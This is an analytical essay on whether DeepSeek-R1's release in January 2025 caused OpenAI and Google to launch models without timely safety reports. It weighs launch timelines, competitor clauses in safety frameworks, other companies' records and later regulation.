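Exempting GPT-4.1 because it was not a "frontier" model sets a worrying precedent. The standard for "frontier" rises whenever a company builds a better model, so GPT-4.1 could fall short of it in April 2025 despite beating GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of the previous year, at coding. If a company exempts every model weaker than its best one, the exempt models will become more capable each year, and they may also be the cheapest and most widely used. The spokesperson did not define "frontier", so outsiders had no way to predict which model OpenAI would exempt next.

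## Did DeepSeek-R1 cause the change?

Some things got worse in early 2025. OpenAI launched models about twice as often, so its lapses also became more frequent, and it openly declined to write a card for GPT-4.1. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as a finished product without a card. All of this happened within three months of R1's release, and there are good reasons to suspect a connection, including a public promise by OpenAI's chief executive.

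### The case for blaming DeepSeek

Investors took a week to react to R1. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, cutting its market value by close to $600 billion, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. It was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Nusca (2025) reported double-digit falls at other chipmakers. Michigan Public (2025) noted that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in the American App Store.

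That night Sam Altman wrote a post, quoted in The Hill, calling R1 "an impressive model" and saying that it was invigorating to have a new competitor. He added, "we will pull up some releases." This is the best single piece of evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's launches, because the head of the company said in a post about DeepSeek that he would bring some of them forward.

Altman did not say which releases he meant, but deep research fits, because OpenAI launched it six days later and was still testing it after subscribers started using it.

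Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had described this effect in advance. He told The Guardian in late January that a company that thinks it is far ahead can be prudent, but may speed up and give less attention to safety if it sees a rival at its own level. OpenAI's position did seem to change in this way. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at Futurum Group, told TechTarget that OpenAI had until recently been "kind of unchallenged" in science and engineering, and that DeepSeek had changed that perception.

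OpenAI's leaders kept talking about DeepSeek. By 1 February Altman was saying that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that America's lead in AI was narrow and shrinking. But OpenAI was lobbying for government help, which gave it a reason to make its rivals sound threatening.

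The evidence that R1 caused the change is weaker for Google. Demis Hassabis said in February that DeepSeek's model was probably the best work he had seen from China, but that it contained no new scientific advance and the hype was a little exaggerated. He may have been playing down a threat. Still, Google is not known to have made a promise like Altman's, and it made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available slightly later than it had planned before R1.

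### The clause about rivals in OpenAI's framework

On 15 April 2025, the day after it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), caused an argument by saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

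The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower than that sentence suggests. The rival's model must have reached the High or Critical level in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, such as biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards in that area only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this.

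DeepSeek is an obvious candidate for the unnamed rival, because people who download its models can remove the safeguards with some further training. But R1 almost certainly did not meet the clause's condition. It was about as capable as o1, and the day after publishing the clause OpenAI concluded that o3, a much stronger model, was still below High. If OpenAI wrote the clause with DeepSeek in mind, it was probably thinking of a later model.

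Anthropic had adopted a similar clause three months before R1. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the company says it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It reasons that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

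Anthropic's footnote is looser than OpenAI's clause in two respects. It applies even if a rival is only about to pass the threshold, and Anthropic does not promise to remain safer than that rival. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge the overall risk and to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix on the subject, "Commitments Related to Competitors".

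OpenAI could therefore have taken the idea from Anthropic. It acknowledges in its framework that another feature, the internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, parallels Anthropic's policy. The clause is weaker evidence that DeepSeek changed OpenAI's mind than that AI companies in general worry about less careful rivals.

The clause also has little to do with documentation. It would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards, but it doesn't allow the company to publish a card late, and OpenAI would have to publish more than usual if it used the clause.

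A less controversial part of the update, about when OpenAI will publish its findings, matters more here. OpenAI promises to publish them "for major deployments" in the framework and "with each frontier model release" in the announcement. It lists GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 as releases for which it has done so. The list omits GPT-4.1, released a day earlier. The excuse that OpenAI's spokesperson had given for GPT-4.1 was now close to written policy, and OpenAI did not connect it to any rival.

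### Whom the critics blamed

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the new framework. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions, and that "little by little, they've been eroding everything they once promised". Both men blamed competition, but neither mentioned DeepSeek. Tegmark's remark implies the race was already under way, and Marcus described a gradual decline.

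Steven Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see an update. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw "an emerging pattern among AI developers" of launching models before, or without, publishing the documentation they had promised. "Emerging" suggests she thought the pattern was fairly recent, but she did not say when it began or why.

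Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic, dated the problem much earlier. He told Wired that he had been dismayed partly by OpenAI's direction on safety. As the issues became more serious, he said in a passage that Transformer quotes, "the company started moving in the opposite direction". Amodei competes with OpenAI and is hardly neutral, but he was talking about a period more than four years before R1.

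Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, called the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. He did not attribute it to pressure from a Chinese rival. He cited another Wired article, which reported that Google had a record of rushing product tests and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns. The article also reported that Google's trust and safety teams had added new roles after the complaints.

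Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation would apply to any year. According to City AM, he said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, "and they're all in a rush".

The people who named DeepSeek, such as Bengio and Hinchcliffe, were mostly talking about competition in the weeks after R1, before most of the lapses. Critics of the lapses tended to blame competition in general or a lack of regulation, and the Financial Times' sources had American rivals in mind. None of these critics could see OpenAI's or Google's internal plans, so they could be wrong about the companies' motives.

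### Launch plans before and after R1

R1 cannot have caused a decision that a company made before 20 January, so the first test is whether a launch was already planned by then. A decision made after that date may still have had nothing to do with R1, so the test can only rule R1 out as a cause.

o3-mini came out on 31 January, eleven days after R1, and could easily be mistaken for a response to it. But when OpenAI unveiled o3 and o3-mini on 20 December, Altman said he expected o3-mini by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that", VentureBeat reported. On 17 January, three days before R1, he announced that o3-mini was finished and would launch in a couple of weeks, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*. The launch came exactly two weeks later. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* made the same point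 before the release.

OpenAI's December schedule was already ambitious. In an interview that week, Altman had suggested that he would prefer a federal testing framework to be in place before OpenAI released new reasoning models. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* pointed out that this seemed to conflict with a launch in January, about six weeks away. Safety researchers did get access first (Fortune, 2024), but OpenAI had committed to a date a month before R1, without waiting for the government.

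The release of the full o3 is harder to reconcile with the view that R1 sped everything up. Futurism's *Hasty Reversal* reports that OpenAI's executives had said they would launch it in February or March. On 12 February, Altman cancelled the separate release in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), saying that OpenAI's range of models had become too complicated and that o3 would become part of GPT-5, which was months away. On 4 April he announced a "change of plans" (also reproduced by Willison, 2025), and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April.

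OpenAI therefore released its most capable model at least two weeks later than it had planned before R1, even if o3 was one of the releases that Altman meant to pull up.

He did not mention China when he explained the April reversal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-5 could be much better than expected, that combining everything in one system was harder than OpenAI had thought, and that the company needed enough computing capacity to meet demand. He did not mention Google either, although he changed the plan ten days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) noted that Google's model had beaten o3-mini on many benchmarks and described the launch of o3 as an attempt to retake the lead.

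| Launch | Date announced before R1 | Actual date | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | End of January | 31 January | Same day |
| Deep research | None known | 2 February | 23 days later |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general availability | January | 5 February | 69 days later |
| GPT-4.5 | None known | 27 February | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None known | 25 March | 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | None known | 14 April | None |
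| o3 | Soon after o3-mini, later February or March | 16 April | Same day |

Companies published a report on launch day for two of the three launches they had announced before R1, and for one of the four they had not. This difference would be expected if R1 had led to hurried, unplanned launches with poor documentation, but it could also be chance. If three same-day reports were distributed at random among the seven launches, the three announced before R1 would get at least two of them 37% of the time. Companies also tend to announce their most important models early and to document those models best, which could explain the difference without R1.

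Deep research is still the release most likely to have suffered from Altman's promise. But competition from another American company could also explain the rush. Google had launched a product with the same name and much the same purpose in December, so OpenAI had a reason to hurry before R1 appeared.

R1 most clearly changed OpenAI's policy on open models. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously chosen not to release any partly because Chinese companies would use its technology to improve their own. After R1, Altman said OpenAI needed a new strategy, and at the end of March the company announced that it would release an open model. Rao, one of the people Fortune interviewed, doubted that even this was a big reaction to DeepSeek, but he thought OpenAI would lose influence if it ignored developers who wanted open models.

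OpenAI then delayed the open model in July, saying that it needed to run more safety tests, and released it in August with a model card. So the product most easily traced to R1 was fairly well documented. The risk was greater than usual, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and that probably made OpenAI more careful. Still, the release shows that a company could compete with DeepSeek without skipping the report.

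### Other causes in the same weeks

A comparison of dates cannot separate R1 from anything else that changed in late January, and a good deal did.

Donald Trump took office on the day R1 came out and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours. The order had required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to publish anything, so revoking it removed no duty to publish a system card. It also covered only models trained with enormous computing power, probably few or none of those released in 2024.

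The repeal's indirect effect may have been larger. A company that has to compile test results for officials can publish a summary with little extra work. Companies could also infer from the repeal that the government no longer cared much about the promises they had made to Biden's White House. In February JD Vance, the new vice president, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A company deciding whether to delay a launch until a report was ready had less to fear from Washington than a month earlier.

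The change of government has the same weakness as DeepSeek-R1 as an explanation, since OpenAI and Google both had lapses while Biden was still in office. It might account for some worsening, but no executive is known to have said that it affected a model's documentation, whereas Altman's post is at least some evidence for the R1 explanation.

American companies were also competing hard with each other. TechTarget compared deep research with a tool that Anthropic had launched in October, and Reuters' January story about o3-mini named Google as OpenAI's rival. Between mid-February and early April, xAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released major models. R1 was one more competitor among many, though an unusually cheap one.

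The third possible cause is that advances in reasoning made models faster to improve. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for the update, saying that it could deploy better models "more often than ever." Developers used to need a long and expensive training run for each big improvement. With reasoning models, they could improve an existing model through more reinforcement learning, which takes less time. OpenAI concluded that it needed more automated tests to keep up, with occasional deeper studies by experts.

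Launches started to become more frequent before R1. OpenAI unveiled o3 just 99 days after it released o1-preview, and two of its six launches between R1 and June were models it had announced in December. So launches would have become more frequent in 2025 even without DeepSeek.

The technical explanation also fits the launch count. If R1 had made OpenAI more careless about each launch, the share of launches with a lapse should have risen, but it did not rise in that small sample.

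But R1 may also have affected the pace. Altman said it would, and OpenAI's public launches sped up only at the end of January, more than four months after its first reasoning model came out. Part of the increase was already planned, and some of the rest may well have been a response to DeepSeek. It is impossible to say how much without knowing the release dates OpenAI had in mind before 20 January for deep research, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1.

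### Other companies before and after R1

Comparing OpenAI and Google with other companies helps test whether R1 caused the change. If other companies had similar lapses before R1, then lapses can happen without it. R1's release was also not enough on its own to cause a lapse if some companies kept publishing reports on time afterward.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published three months before R1, describes a small number of cases in which the company found it had not met the full letter of its safety policy. Anthropic had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, it might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers.

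Anthropic said that these cases posed minimal risk and that it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. The lapses were much less serious than a missing system card, and the public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic concluded, among other things, that its policy needed more flexibility. That is a sensible response to a badly designed rule, but it also means that Anthropic loosened its own rules after breaking them, well before R1 drew attention.

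Elon Musk's xAI is a plainer example. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In August it released Grok-2 without a safety report, while presenting the model as a rival to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Users were soon making fake pictures of politicians with its image generator. xAI also released Grok 3 without a report in February 2025, four weeks after R1.

xAI's record shows that a company could ignore its promise without any help from DeepSeek. It reveals nothing about whether R1 made things worse, because a company that publishes no reports cannot publish fewer.

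After R1, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its system card on the same day, 24 February. Transformer noted in March that Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta" published cards with new models while Google had not. These companies all faced the same Chinese competitor, and Anthropic was much smaller than Google and had less money. Their differences in publishing cards must come mainly from their own priorities and habits. R1 could still have pushed each company a little, with visible results only where the habit of publishing cards was already weak.

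### Did reporting recover?

If the lapses were a panicked reaction to R1, reporting should have improved as the panic passed. Nvidia's shares had more than recovered by the summer of 2025, and some reporting did improve. METR had more time to test GPT-5 in August than it had for any earlier OpenAI model whose testing period is known, and by November Google was publishing model cards on the day it opened a preview.

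Other explanations fit this recovery at least as well. Google published three cards in one week of April, soon after journalists complained and less than three months after the market shock. Competition did not ease during 2025, but from August, European rules on general-purpose AI gave the companies a legal reason to document their models.

Two independent ratings of AI companies do not settle the question, because they moved in opposite directions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The AI Safety Index, from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each in December 2024, a month before R1. In July 2025, three months after Tegmark had said that the race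 to the bottom was speeding up, the index gave OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

The two indexes measure different things. Much of the Stanford index covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, and its questions and some of the companies changed between the last two rounds. Those rounds were nineteen months apart, so the index cannot show whether the decline came before or after R1. The Future of Life Institute's grades are better timed for this purpose, but they cover a company's whole approach to safety and depend on a panel's judgment. A company could earn a better grade for its safety framework while publishing its model cards late.

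Since 1 January 2026, recovery has become even harder to interpret, because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires some of these reports. A large developer must publish one by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outsiders' role in them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company that publishes on time may therefore have become more careful, or it may just want to avoid a fine.

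The law addresses some of the excuses companies made in 2025. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can no longer exempt a model merely because it has built a better one. The law also applies whenever a company makes such a model available to others, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google described its experimental releases as a way to gather feedback. A company might still try that argument, but it would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can use.

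OpenAI responded with a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new policy also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, less than two years after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release is often a better answer to manipulation than testing beforehand. But legal requirements led it to bring the subject back into its formal policies, which competitive pressure alone had given it no reason to do.

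Lapses that continued under the law are better evidence about the cause than reports published on time. OpenAI published no safety results for o1 pro before R1, and apparently none for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, more than a year after R1. The law may not have required any for GPT-5.4 Pro, though, because it is a stronger setting of an existing model.
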